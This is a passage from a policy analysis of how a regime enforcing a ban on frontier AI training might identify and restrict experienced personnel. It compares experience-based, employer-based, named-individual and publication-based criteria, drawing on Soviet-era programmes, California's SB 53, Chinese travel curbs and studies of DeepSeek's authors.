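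This upkeep would be even harder for an AI regime. Australia is writing about one employer, which knows what each of its jobs involves. OpenAI and Anthropic give many researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", so a list of job titles would distinguish almost none of them. The drafter would have to classify people by what they did on a particular project, which perhaps only their former colleagues know.

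Another gap is that the Act's definition of a defence staff member covers uniformed personnel and public servants but not private contractors. A second offence partly fills this gap by forbidding any Australian citizen or permanent resident to train a foreign military or government body, without authorisation, in military tactics or in technology on the military part of Australia's export control list. This offence applies regardless of the person's experience. An AI regime could similarly cover anyone, listed or not, who instructs a foreign developer in large-scale training. It could not copy the Act's focus on governments, though, because the foreign developers would mostly be private companies.

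If a ban works, a waiting period also means that the list only shrinks, because nobody gains new experience of the frontier and so nobody joins as others leave. Under the longest period in the Australian amendments, a person who stopped work on the day of the ban would drop off after ten years, but Scher and colleagues think their halt might last for decades. The drafter must either believe that the experience will have lost its value after ten years or let the regime extend the period, with stated reasons.

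### Who certifies it

American officials faced a certification problem in the 1990s, when they began paying former Soviet weapons scientists and had to decide who counted as one. Some of the money went through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) explains that governments set up the center because they feared a large exodus of weapons experts. A second programme, the Department of Energy's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, sent some of its payments through the ISTC.

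Nobody knew how many people qualified. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff, 2001) put the number of Soviet weapons scientists at 30,000 to 75,000. The same audit, summarised in GAO's *State Department Oversight of Science Centers Program*, found that the State Department, which funded the American share of the science centres, had incomplete information on how many senior scientists there were and where they worked. The department also had no access to those at critical institutes under the Russian defence ministry.

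The definitions looked careful. The Department of Energy sorted participants by whether they had direct experience of designing, producing or testing weapons of mass destruction, experience with the underlying technology, or no relevant experience. At least 60% of the people on each project had to have relevant experience from before 1991. The ISTC used finer codes, including nine for nuclear work, such as designing detonators or equipment for separating plutonium. Each participant declared his own code, and the director of his institute certified it, followed by the ministry above the institute.

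In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the Energy Department's results on 97 projects with usable payment records. Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472 (54%) had not claimed any weapons experience, and they received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. Fifty-eight of the projects did not meet the 60% requirement. Some 972 participants (15%) were born in 1970 or later, which made them too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. GAO chose the projects by judgement and warned that the results do not describe the whole programme.

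The programme's precision on these projects was 46% if every declaration was true, but the declarations may not have been. A different audit found that 90% of the people on one project lacked weapons experience. Officials at the American laboratory in charge replied that the participants had instructions not to discuss such experience. GAO found that the project's leader and other scientists had been free to declare their backgrounds, which weakens the officials' explanation but doesn't disprove it. According to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), the Energy Department's nuclear agency accepted the call for more rigorous documentation of scientists' backgrounds but rejected the report's overall conclusion.

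The errors got through a review with eight to ten stages, at most of which reviewers read the same unverified claims. Russia refused to supply scientists' résumés, and three American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask about people's backgrounds. Of the three bodies that made the payments, only the one in Ukraine interviewed a sample of participants. Officials at five American laboratories said they lacked the time or means to check credentials and thought this was the department's job, but the department usually checked only the leading scientists and a few of their colleagues.

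Staff lists also changed after the review. One project's proposal listed 27 people, but 152 were eventually paid. On another, the department approved 18 people, but only five of them were among the 24 who were paid.

The people who certified the lists had their own interests. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which had little to do with the programme's purpose. Similarly, an AI company that wants to hire freely might certify too few of its staff, and one that fears losing them to rivals might certify too many, since a covered person is harder for a foreign competitor to hire.

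The Soviet scientists had no strong reason to deny their past, because the programme offered them work, but a covered AI researcher has good reason to hide hers, because she could lose the right to take a job abroad. The share of false denials under the AI regime would probably be higher than whatever it was in Russia.

Under a better procedure, the company would certify who worked on each run while the records are fresh, and officials would check a random sample of entries against evidence the company does not control. Each person listed should receive her entry and be able to contest it. Officials should also check who actually did the work, because the names the Energy Department approved often differed from those on the payroll.

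### What could prove someone's experience

Officials could draw on five kinds of evidence, and each has trouble with former staff, contractors or secretive companies.

| Evidence | Former staff | Contractors | Companies that publish nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records | The company may have deleted accounts or closed | The agency that supplied them may hold the records | Useful only if officials can get inside |
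| Contributor lists | Some lists mark people who left, others may drop them | Each company decides whom to credit | No list exists |
| Code logs | The history survives if the company keeps it | Their work may appear under someone else's account | The logs exist but stay private |
| Self-declaration | They may never hear of the duty, or may ignore it | They may not know which model they worked on | Confidentiality agreements may deter them |
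| Interviews | Former colleagues can name them | Colleagues can name those who worked beside them | Possible, if the home state allows it |

Company records are the strongest evidence for current employees, because they combine dates, team assignments and permission to use the training cluster. But a start-up that fails may leave nobody to answer a request for them, and many companies delete old messages on a schedule. A government planning a ban would need to order companies to preserve these records before it announced anything.

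Contributor lists are public and free, but they give little besides a name. Many engineers in China have the same full name when it is written in Latin letters, so an official who found "Wei Zhang" on a list would still have to work out which Wei Zhang it was. The lists also mix people with very different skills.

Code logs show who changed which file and when, so they are good evidence about the engineers who wrote the training software. They show little about a researcher who chose the settings in a meeting or a cluster engineer who replaced failing machines. As AI systems write more of the code, a long log also becomes weaker evidence of the account holder's own skill.

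Interviews can provide evidence that documents cannot. Someone who has run a large training job can explain what went wrong and how the team noticed, while someone who has only read the paper usually gives a tidier account. Interviewees can also name others on the team, and a person whom several colleagues name independently was very likely on it, even if she left years ago or worked for a cloud provider. Colleagues may lie to settle scores or protect friends, so one person's word should not be enough.

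In combination, these choices might produce a clause like this one:

> A covered person is anyone who, within the past five years, spent at least three months working on the design, training code, data selection or cluster operation of a scheduled training run, or had authority to change or stop one. The developer certifies a list of covered people for each run. The authority may add a person based on a company record or the testimony of two independent witnesses, after giving that person a chance to reply.

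Every number in it is open to argument, and five years is the one that deserves the most.

### What published recipes leave for veterans to know

The value of training experience falls as developers publish how they train their models. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes the network, the arithmetic formats and the cluster of 2,048 chips that trained it. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives similar details for a much larger run. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, goes further and releases the training data, code, partly trained versions and logs for its Olmo models. Since 2024 Stanford has taught a course called *Language Modeling from Scratch*, in which students build a small language model and work through data filtering, parallel computing and reinforcement learning. Its lectures are free online.

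A capable team could now learn from public sources much of what only a few companies knew in 2022. Scher's estimate that open-source developers are perhaps several months behind the frontier on algorithms supports this. If half of a departing researcher's remaining secrets became public each year, a quarter would still be secret after two years and about 3% after five. The rate is invented, but at any similar rate a five-year rule would, for most of its duration, restrict people who have few secrets left.

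MIRI's Article VIII would stop researchers from publishing the most important advances, so any methods the leading companies had kept secret when the ban began would stay secret for much longer. Waiting periods that seem long enough while the field publishes freely could therefore be too short under a ban, at least for people who know those methods.

Some knowledge is also hard to convey in reports. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers had kept while training OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. Anyone can read the log, but reading that a run diverged does little to prepare someone to decide, while a run is failing, whether to lower the learning rate or go back to an earlier copy of the weights. Students in university courses practise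 on models so small that a mistake sets them back only an afternoon.

This is the best argument for a rule based on experience, and a ban strengthens it. A rich company can let newcomers learn by wasting a few runs, but a secret project would have few chips and would risk detection each time it restarted. Someone who could get the run right on the first or second attempt would therefore be very valuable to it. Luan has remarked that every decision in a training project interferes with every other one, which suggests why a team cannot simply practice the parts separately.

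Software has taken over some of this work, however. During 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on some 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or nearly eight a day. Only three needed significant manual intervention, because the team had automated the handling of the rest. Experienced engineers built that automation, but a less experienced team can use it, particularly if someone publishes it.

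DeepSeek is the hardest case for the criterion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his researchers were mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral interns and people a few years out of university. They trained progressively larger models and had V3 by the end of that year. A list of people with frontier experience drawn up in early 2023 would have included few if any of them. They did have thousands of chips and the freedom to make mistakes in the open, which a secret project would lack. A list of veterans is worth keeping if chip controls hold, because veterans will be scarce, but if the controls fail, a new team can gain the experience in a year or two without any of its members being on the list.

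## Covering listed employers or named individuals

A rule covering everyone at DeepSeek would have applied to its young engineers from the day they joined, before any of them counted as a veteran. Officials would not have had to prove who did what on each training run, because the company already had a list of its employees. But a rule based on employer also covers many people who could not train a model and misses many who could but work elsewhere. A government can keep amending its list of employers to address this, or it can start naming individuals, as China appears to have done in 2026.

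### Picking out employers by law

California has one of the clearest legal tests for a frontier AI company. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and makes developers publish information about safety. It does not restrict where anyone works, but a drafter could borrow its definitions, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws:

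- A "frontier developer" is a person (in law, this includes a company) who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The computation test has two features worth copying. First, it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but it covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, the required amount of computation. This excludes a hobbyist who adjusts a downloaded model. Second, it counts past training without a time limit, so a company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer even after a ban forces it to stop.

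California's threshold would have to be lower, however, because it is 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and DeepSeek-R1 falls short of it by a factor of about 25. A company could also avoid the test by starting from someone else's large open model and doing further training that uses a tenth of the threshold.

The revenue test would suit a ban badly. Legislators first set it at $100 million to spare small start-ups the paperwork, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A later analysis for the Assembly lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that answered the bill's opponents. But a start-up with no revenue and experienced staff may be the most important employer for a personnel control regime to cover. A ban would also destroy much of the leading companies' revenue, and because the test uses the previous year's figures, a company could drop out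 of the category just as its staff were looking for other work.

SB 53 includes a useful checklist for revising definitions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, considering whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The Act's own test is hard for outsiders to verify, since companies seldom publish how much computation they used and private companies seldom publish their revenue. Updates may also be slow, because the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation and kept the decision for itself.

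Even this California law, which selects companies by computation and revenue, does not treat all of a company's staff alike. Its whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

### Who an employer list gets wrong

A regime that covered every employee would include many lawyers, sales staff and recruiters, and their number would depend on what else the company does. Google credited 1,135 people on Gemini 1.5, and its parent company, Alphabet, had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025. If those 1,135 were the people the regime needed, a rule covering all of Alphabet would have a precision of 0.6%. Meta credited 559 people on Llama 3 and had about 79,000 employees, which gives a precision of 0.7%. The lists are older than the headcounts and cover one model each, but even if they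 were ten times as long, more than nine in ten employees would be wrongly included.

People credited on models make up a larger share of staff at specialist laboratories than at companies with tens of thousands of employees. OpenAI employs thousands, so the 470 people it credited on GPT-5 might be about a tenth of its staff. DeepSeek is smaller still, and the 199 people it credited on V3 were probably most of the company, though not all of them trained models.

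To avoid covering a company's sales staff, a drafter could cover only people who have an account on the company's training cluster. This would exclude sales staff whichever division they work in. Covering a single division would also work, but only until the company reorganised.

Missing people are harder to deal with, because no single payroll contains them.

| Group | Why an employer list misses them | Possible repair | Cost of the repair |
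|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | An agency or cloud provider employs them | Cover everyone with access to the training cluster | Brings in repair technicians |
| Former staff | They left before officials copied the list | Require staff records for earlier years | Reaches people who have changed careers |
| New start-ups | They have no model and no revenue yet | List any company that hires enough covered people | Covers their new colleagues too |
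| Academics | Their universities have trained nothing large | Cover members of joint projects with listed companies | Discourages joint safety research |
| Open-source groups | Volunteers may have no common employer | Cover whoever directs a large training run | Needs a separate way to find the run |

Suppose the regime dealt with start-ups by listing any company with ten covered people. Mira Murati's company would have been listed at once, before it released anything, because of her 20 recruits from OpenAI. The other 40 or so people on her team would also have been covered, because of who their colleagues were. If three of those 40 then left for another new company, officials would have to decide whether they counted towards its ten. They probably should not, unless they had done covered work themselves, or the regime would spread through the industry as people changed jobs.

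Listing employers or named individuals works least well for open-source groups. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord, and trained a language model with 20 billion parameters on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. That model was far too small to matter to a ban, but if a similar group had more chips, the authorities would have only a chat server and some account names to list. The company supplying the chips would be much easier to regulate.

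### Lists of institutions

Governments have already restricted people because of their ties to particular institutions. *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of certain Chinese nationals who sought American student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. The rule covers those with ties to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. The proclamation defines military-civil fusion as acquiring foreign technology to advance China's military. Current funding from such an organisation counts as a tie, as does any present or past employment, study or research there.

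Proclamation 10043 names no organisations. The Secretary of State identifies the people it covers "in his or her sole discretion". The proclamation also exempts students in fields that would not help military-civil fusion, but officials have not published those fields either. Applicants therefore cannot check whether the rule applies to them. CNN's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students* (2021) describes a visa officer who typed for a minute or two, refused a student and gave him a piece of paper stamped "PP10043".

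The number of people affected was uncertain because it depended on how agencies defined military-civil fusion. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) modelled the effect of different definitions in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*. CSET, their research centre, put the number blocked at 3,000 to 5,000 a year, or 16 to 27% of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering annually. The official counts were lower. Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020) gives the State Department's early total of revocations, and the department recorded 1,964 refusals in the 2021 fiscal year. But the pandemic had cut travel by then, and neither count includes people who decided not to apply.

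On 10 June 2026 the US Defense Department updated its separate list of "Chinese military companies", which now names 188, including Alibaba and Baidu, with reasons for each. The department listed Alibaba for its affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Alibaba is challenging the listing in court. The list's direct purpose is to stop the department from doing business with these companies, but Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026) warns that ties to one of them may now lead to a visa refusal. If consular officers use the list as the law firm expects, a former Alibaba accountant who wants to start an American doctorate in machine learning could be refused a visa, while a former DeepSeek engineer might not be, unless officials had put DeepSeek on a list of their own.

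Canada's rule is narrower and easier to obey. *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*, a policy from Canada's industry department (ISED) that took effect on 1 May 2024, applies to university grant applications to advance a sensitive technology. No member of the research team working on the funded activities may be affiliated with, or receive money or in-kind support from, a research organisation connected to a foreign military or security service that could threaten Canada's national security. Applicants attest to this themselves.

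Canada publishes a Named Research Organizations list of more than 100 institutions in China, Iran and Russia, according to Kharon's *Canada identifies over 100 foreign institutions that pose a national security threat*. The grant condition concerns present ties, so a researcher can comply by ending them. According to OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON*, an entry in a database of sanctions lists, the list bars people only from this kind of grant. A mistaken listing therefore loses a Canadian team some funding, which is less serious than a mistake under the American proclamation, which can end a student's career in the United States.

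Canada left the Wuhan Institute of Virology off its list, although the institute was on an American sanctions list. The Government of Canada (2024) explained in a briefing note that its list was for fields where researchers exchange information freely, and that public-health rules would already tightly regulate work with the institute's high-security laboratories. An AI regime could likewise leave out an employer whose staff another law already controls.

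Other agencies often reuse a list for a purpose its compilers did not intend. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced that, from 1 October, researchers could not use its money to collaborate with organisations on American restricted-party lists. The University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update July 13-17 2026* (2026) cites a report in the journal *Science* that this would effectively end almost all NSF-funded work with Chinese scientists, because those lists include hundreds of leading universities and institutes. Visa officers, banks and grant agencies would probably reuse a list of AI employers in the same way. The law could state which consequences may follow from a listing and forbid any others.

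### China names individuals

China's controls on AI staff began as advice. At the end of February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that authorities were telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025) summarised the report for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that a foreign government might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Executives who still went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they did and whom they met. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that month. GZERO Media (2025) noted that officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai had issued warnings but that no official ban existed.

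*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says that by May 2026 government agencies had begun requiring selected people to get approval before travelling abroad, including founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Beijing had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, and state enterprises are known to hold senior executives' passports, but extending such controls to private companies was unusual. It was also unusual that officials were adding people according to their assessed importance to the country rather than only their seniority or employer.

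In September, China extended the restrictions to families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also from Bloomberg, reports that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more. It was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list.

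All of this comes from unnamed sources. Nobody has published the list, its criteria or its length, and the ministry Bloomberg contacted did not respond. The two Bloomberg reports agree with each other and with the *Journal*'s earlier one, but they may share sources. The outline is probably right, but claims about who is on the list or how officials assess importance are less certain.

Some journalists and lawyers link the list to the case of Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta for $2 billion. The *Financial Times* reported that authorities barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the deal. Beijing eventually ordered Meta to unwind it. Bloomberg's sources said the travel restrictions were not necessarily connected to the case.

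China also has a published rule, the State Council's regulation on exit and entry, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments forbid a citizen to leave if the citizen has violated export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, an English translation beside the Chinese text). Exit bans on two other grounds in the article last six months to three years, but this one has no fixed term. The authority must give the person its reasons in writing, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

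Lawyers disagree about how far Article 4 reaches. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read it as requiring an actual violation, so that officials cannot stop someone from leaving solely because of his occupation or employer. They add that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese export-control centre, treats the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a specific law such as an export control law. The text favours Song and Guan's reading, although the words "other regulations" leave officials some room. If Song and Guan are right, the approval list reported by Bloomberg must rest on some other authority or on unwritten pressure.

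Even the narrower reading may soon cover many more AI engineers, because it depends on what counts as controlled technology. On 16 October 2026 Chinese ministries published a draft export catalogue that would add 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), restricted items would include the weights and source code of products above certain performance thresholds. The draft would also restrict core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. It would not cover technology and research already in the public domain. If the ministries adopt the draft, an engineer who took a controlled method to a foreign employer without a licence could face an exit ban on his next visit home. The rule would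 then depend on the information he shared, much as American secrecy law does for nuclear weapons, and officials would not need to judge his importance.

### Designation in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan also single out people in strategic industries, but under published criteria. South Korea's law on national high-tech strategic industries took effect in August 2022 and covers fields such as semiconductors, displays and batteries. A company that holds a designated technology can ask to have its key specialists designated. It can then sign contracts with them that limit moves to foreign competitors for a set period and require them to report later jobs. If the company fears a leak abroad, it can ask the industry ministry for the specialist's entry and exit records.

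Taiwan amended its law on relations with mainland China in 2022 to require people who work on listed core technologies with government funding above a set level to get approval before travelling to the mainland. This requirement continues for three years after they leave the work, and violators face fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. The government published its first list in December 2023. It covers 22 technologies, including advanced chip manufacturing.

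| | China's reported approval list | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a person comes under the rule | Officials judge that she matters | Her employer seeks her designation | She works on a funded project in a listed technology |
| Main restriction | Approval for travel abroad | Contract limiting moves to foreign competitors | Approval for travel to mainland China |
| After she leaves the job | Unknown | As long as the contract provides | Three years |
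| Published criteria | No | Yes | Yes |

Taiwan's rule is the easiest for researchers to apply to themselves, since they know who funds their projects and can look up the technology. But engineers at a private chip company that pays for its own research do not need approval, however valuable their knowledge. An AI regime based on government funding would miss nearly everyone who works on frontier training, because private companies pay for most of it. It could instead use another recorded fact, such as work on a training run that the authorities have licensed or monitored.

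South Korea's approach relies on companies because they know better than officials which engineers would be hard to replace. But a company also has commercial reasons to choose people whom rivals want to hire, whether or not they hold dangerous knowledge. Under a ban, the company may have closed the department that would have nominated the engineers, and former employees have little reason to sign a new contract.

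### What naming gains and costs

The main advantage of naming people is that it can cover those whom no general rule describes. An official could add a retired research lead, the organiser of an open-source project or the founder of a company with no revenue, and leave out the sales staff. Naming is also quick. When DeepSeek became prominent, Chinese officials could approach its leading engineers without first amending a definition of "frontier developer".

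How well a list picks out the right people depends on what officials know, though. The people Bloomberg describes are founders, executives and researchers, who tend to be visible. A chief executive is easy to name but may know little about training a model. A cluster engineer with no publications may be harder to replace than any of these people, and officials would probably learn about her only from colleagues, who may be her friends or competitors.

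Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Someone who does not know the criteria cannot show that she does not meet them, and outside researchers cannot sample an unpublished list to measure its precision. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who warned that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily. He was discussing the published exit rules, but his warning applies more strongly to a list with no published rules. Publishing the names, however, would give foreign recruiters and intelligence services a directory of the people most worth approaching. A workable compromise is to publish the criteria and the number of people listed, and to tell each person privately.

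Naming individuals also gives ambitious people a reason to leave early. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* notes that engineers who hope to work abroad may go before officials list them, and that Chinese researchers already abroad may decide not to return. Nobody has measured either effect, but a simple calculation shows how many engineers would have to leave early to make the list ineffective.

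Suppose a country has 200 people whose emigration would matter, and 5% of them, or ten, leave each year. Officials list 120 of them and stop all 120 from going. If the other 80 kept leaving at the old rate, the country would lose four people a year instead of ten. But if fear of being listed next raised their rate to 12.5%, it would lose ten again. In general, a list with recall r stops reducing departures once unlisted people become 1/(1 − r) times as likely to leave. That multiple is 2.5 at 60% recall, ten at 90%, and about 1.4 at 30%. The real margin is smaller, because the calculation assumes that no listed person escapes and ignores researchers abroad who stay there.

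A slowly growing list of prominent people is the worst design, because it warns everyone else while it still misses many of the relevant experts. A regime could remove much of the incentive to evade it by listing employers first and naming individuals later. On the day a ban began, the law would cover everyone who had held an account on a listed company's training cluster during the previous year, including contractors and people who had since resigned. Resigning the week before or keeping a low profile would therefore not exempt anyone. Officials would then have 90 days to name those who needed longer restrictions and release the rest.

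This would restrict thousands of people for three months, most of them unnecessarily, and would not reach anyone who had already left the country. It would also require the government to keep its preparations quiet, which is difficult in a democracy that has to pass the law first. A legislature could partly address this by dating the look-back period from the day the bill was introduced. The law would then cover an engineer who left her job during the debate, but she could still leave the country before the vote.

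## Covering people by their publications

Officials could use published papers to find people who are on no company's current payroll, such as professors, volunteers and engineers who left years ago. Author lists are public and dated, and they remain available after the authors change jobs. To turn them into a list of covered people, officials would have to choose venues and topics, collect the papers, work out which person each name refers to, set a threshold, and repeat the process as new papers appear. Researchers who study scientific careers have already done most of this, but only to describe groups, where a single error barely changes an average. If officials made the same error, a named person could lose a job or the right to travel.

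### Choosing venues and topics

One of the best-known surveys of this kind is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It uses researchers with papers accepted at the December 2022 NeurIPS conference as a proxy for roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains why the compilers preferred conference papers to citation counts. Survey papers attract citations because they are easy to cite, a paper on a narrow subject may be the only one available to cite, and some authors form "citation cartels". Conference reviewers also have biases, which anonymous review reduces but does not remove.

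The 2022 conference accepted 2,671 papers, too many for the compilers to trace every author's career. They drew 186 papers at random and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages, recording each person's universities, current employer and country, and whether the person was still a student. They also traced all 955 people who wrote the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation, which they regard as roughly the top 2%.

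MacroPolo gives the random sample a margin of error of 7% at 95% confidence. This matches a calculation based on the 186 papers, since 1.96 × √(0.25/186) is 7.2%, or 6.9% after correcting for drawing from a finite set. Treating the 867 authors as independent would have given 3.3%, but co-authors often share an employer and a country, so the larger margin is more appropriate.

This method can estimate what share of authors work for companies, but it cannot produce a register because it leaves most of the conference's authors untraced. Before writing a rule, a drafter could still use sampling to estimate what share of NeurIPS papers concern subjects that MIRI's draft agreement would restrict. If two reviewers each read the same 190 random papers from the 2025 conference, they could estimate this to within about seven percentage points. How often they disagreed would show how vague the definition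 of restricted subjects was.

A rule that covered everyone with a NeurIPS paper would expand with the conference, which accepted 1,428 papers in 2019. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025. That is 3.7 times as many accepted papers as in 2019, though the acceptance rate, 24.5%, was close to that of earlier years. The drafter would also have to say whether workshop papers count. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of the 477 workshops proposed this year.

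Covering only authors whose papers are chosen for oral presentation would keep the list short, but its length would depend on how many papers the organisers choose. They chose about 0.5% of submissions in 2019 and nearly 2% in 2022.

Counting preprints, which authors post online without peer review, would be worse. *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period. Generative AI has made papers easier to write, and some authors split one study into several. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. A rule that required five preprints would mostly select people who write a lot.

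Some important work on training appears outside these venues. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a modified version of Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) that its inventor described in a 2024 blog post.

Officials would also have to filter the papers by topic. CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions this year, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Its award candidates included a method for blurring the background of phone photographs and another for outlining tumours in medical scans, applications that MIRI's draft would not restrict.

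Titles are a poor guide, though. In February 2024, DeepSeek researchers published a paper on mathematical reasoning, which sounds like an application, but it introduced the reinforcement-learning method that the company later used to train R1. FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026* notes that the conference now separates theory, use-oriented research, negative results and other types of paper. This might help with sorting, but if authors choose the type themselves, anyone who wanted to avoid attention could pick a harmless-sounding one.

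Even an accurate filter would flag many harmless papers. Suppose a tenth of the 5,290 papers, or 529, concern restricted subjects, and reviewers or software correctly flag 90% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag 476 relevant papers and 238 irrelevant ones, a precision of 67%. Officials would then have to review every author on all 714.

### Working out who an author is

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, two Stanford researchers identified much of its staff from public papers alone. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every author listed on five DeepSeek papers, and used software to map each author's affiliations over time. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 authors and affiliations for 201.

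Zegart and Johnston learned a great deal about a private Chinese company without access to its records, which shows that a foreign government could assemble a list of candidates in weeks. But their study contains mistakes that would matter in a legal register. They describe the five papers as all of the company's openly available research, but it has published others, including the mathematics paper. They count 223 authors, but their breakdown by number of papers adds up to 222.

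Even the author list of a single paper was uncertain. For the R1 report, the lists in the file and on the accompanying web page differed on nine people. Zegart and Johnston merged the two lists and gave the total as 200 in one place and 201 in another, but their own counts of the names add up to 199.

Shared names caused larger problems. The study links DeepSeek's authors to American institutions including Pfizer, Amgen, several hospitals and Creative Commons, a non-profit known for its copyright licences. One of the "most influential" researchers in the group was apparently affiliated with Stony Brook University in New York for more than a decade, but a professor of atmospheric science there has the same name. Zegart and Johnston also report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although press profiles describe a career spent in China.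 The catalogue probably merged both men with namesakes. An official relying on it could have registered the atmospheric scientist as an AI expert.

These mergers may also affect one of the study's main findings. Zegart and Johnston dispute the common view that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced researchers, because DeepSeek's authors had more publications and citations than that view implies. If some of those papers belong to other people, the team was less experienced than these records suggest.

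Matching may become harder as a team grows. In a June 2026 update, the same researchers at the Hoover Institution knew the affiliations of 271 of the 356 authors on seven DeepSeek papers, or 76%, compared with 90% a year earlier. In the original study, authors without known affiliations had published very little and were probably junior, so a catalogue is likely to miss the newest recruits first.

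Conference organisers hold better information. NeurIPS requires every author to have a profile on OpenReview, its submissions website. The NeurIPS handbook asks people to declare all their affiliations, including part-time consulting, their doctoral advisers, and everyone with whom they have written original research in the past three years. These declarations would help distinguish many researchers who share a name. But researchers supply them so that the conference can avoid conflicts of interest, and they would probably declare less if governments used the information for vetting.

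An author's employer can be unclear even when it is certain who the author is. AI World, a website that analysed the 2025 conference, found that many leading authors combine university posts with jobs at major AI laboratories. In such cases, MacroPolo used the affiliation in the email address on the paper. This is reasonable for national statistics, but it would classify a professor who spends most of her week at a company as an academic if she used her university address.

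Publication records don't identify people who work under pseudonyms. In June 2023 a hobbyist using the name kaiokendev posted a way to make Meta's Llama models handle longer texts. Meta researchers published essentially the same idea that month under their real names. A search of author lists would find only the Meta researchers.

### Setting and updating the threshold

The DeepSeek papers show how much the choice of threshold matters, using the counts in the 2025 study.

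| Who would be covered | Number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of any of the five papers | 222 | Includes annotators and business staff |
| Authors of at least three | 145 | Leaves out recent recruits |
| Authors of all five | 31 | Leaves out everyone who joined after the first |
| Core contributors to R1 | 18 | Depends on a label the company chose |

The widest rule would cover people whose jobs had little to do with model design. The V3 report lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two in mixed roles. (Scher and colleagues use a total of 199, probably because they count those two twice.) If the rule were meant to cover only research and engineering staff, its precision on this report would be 75%.

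DeepSeek also changed whom it credited as an author. Its first paper named 53 people in business, compliance, annotation and design but did not list them as authors. Forty of them were later listed as authors on at least one other DeepSeek paper, so the change could have brought an annotator under the rule.

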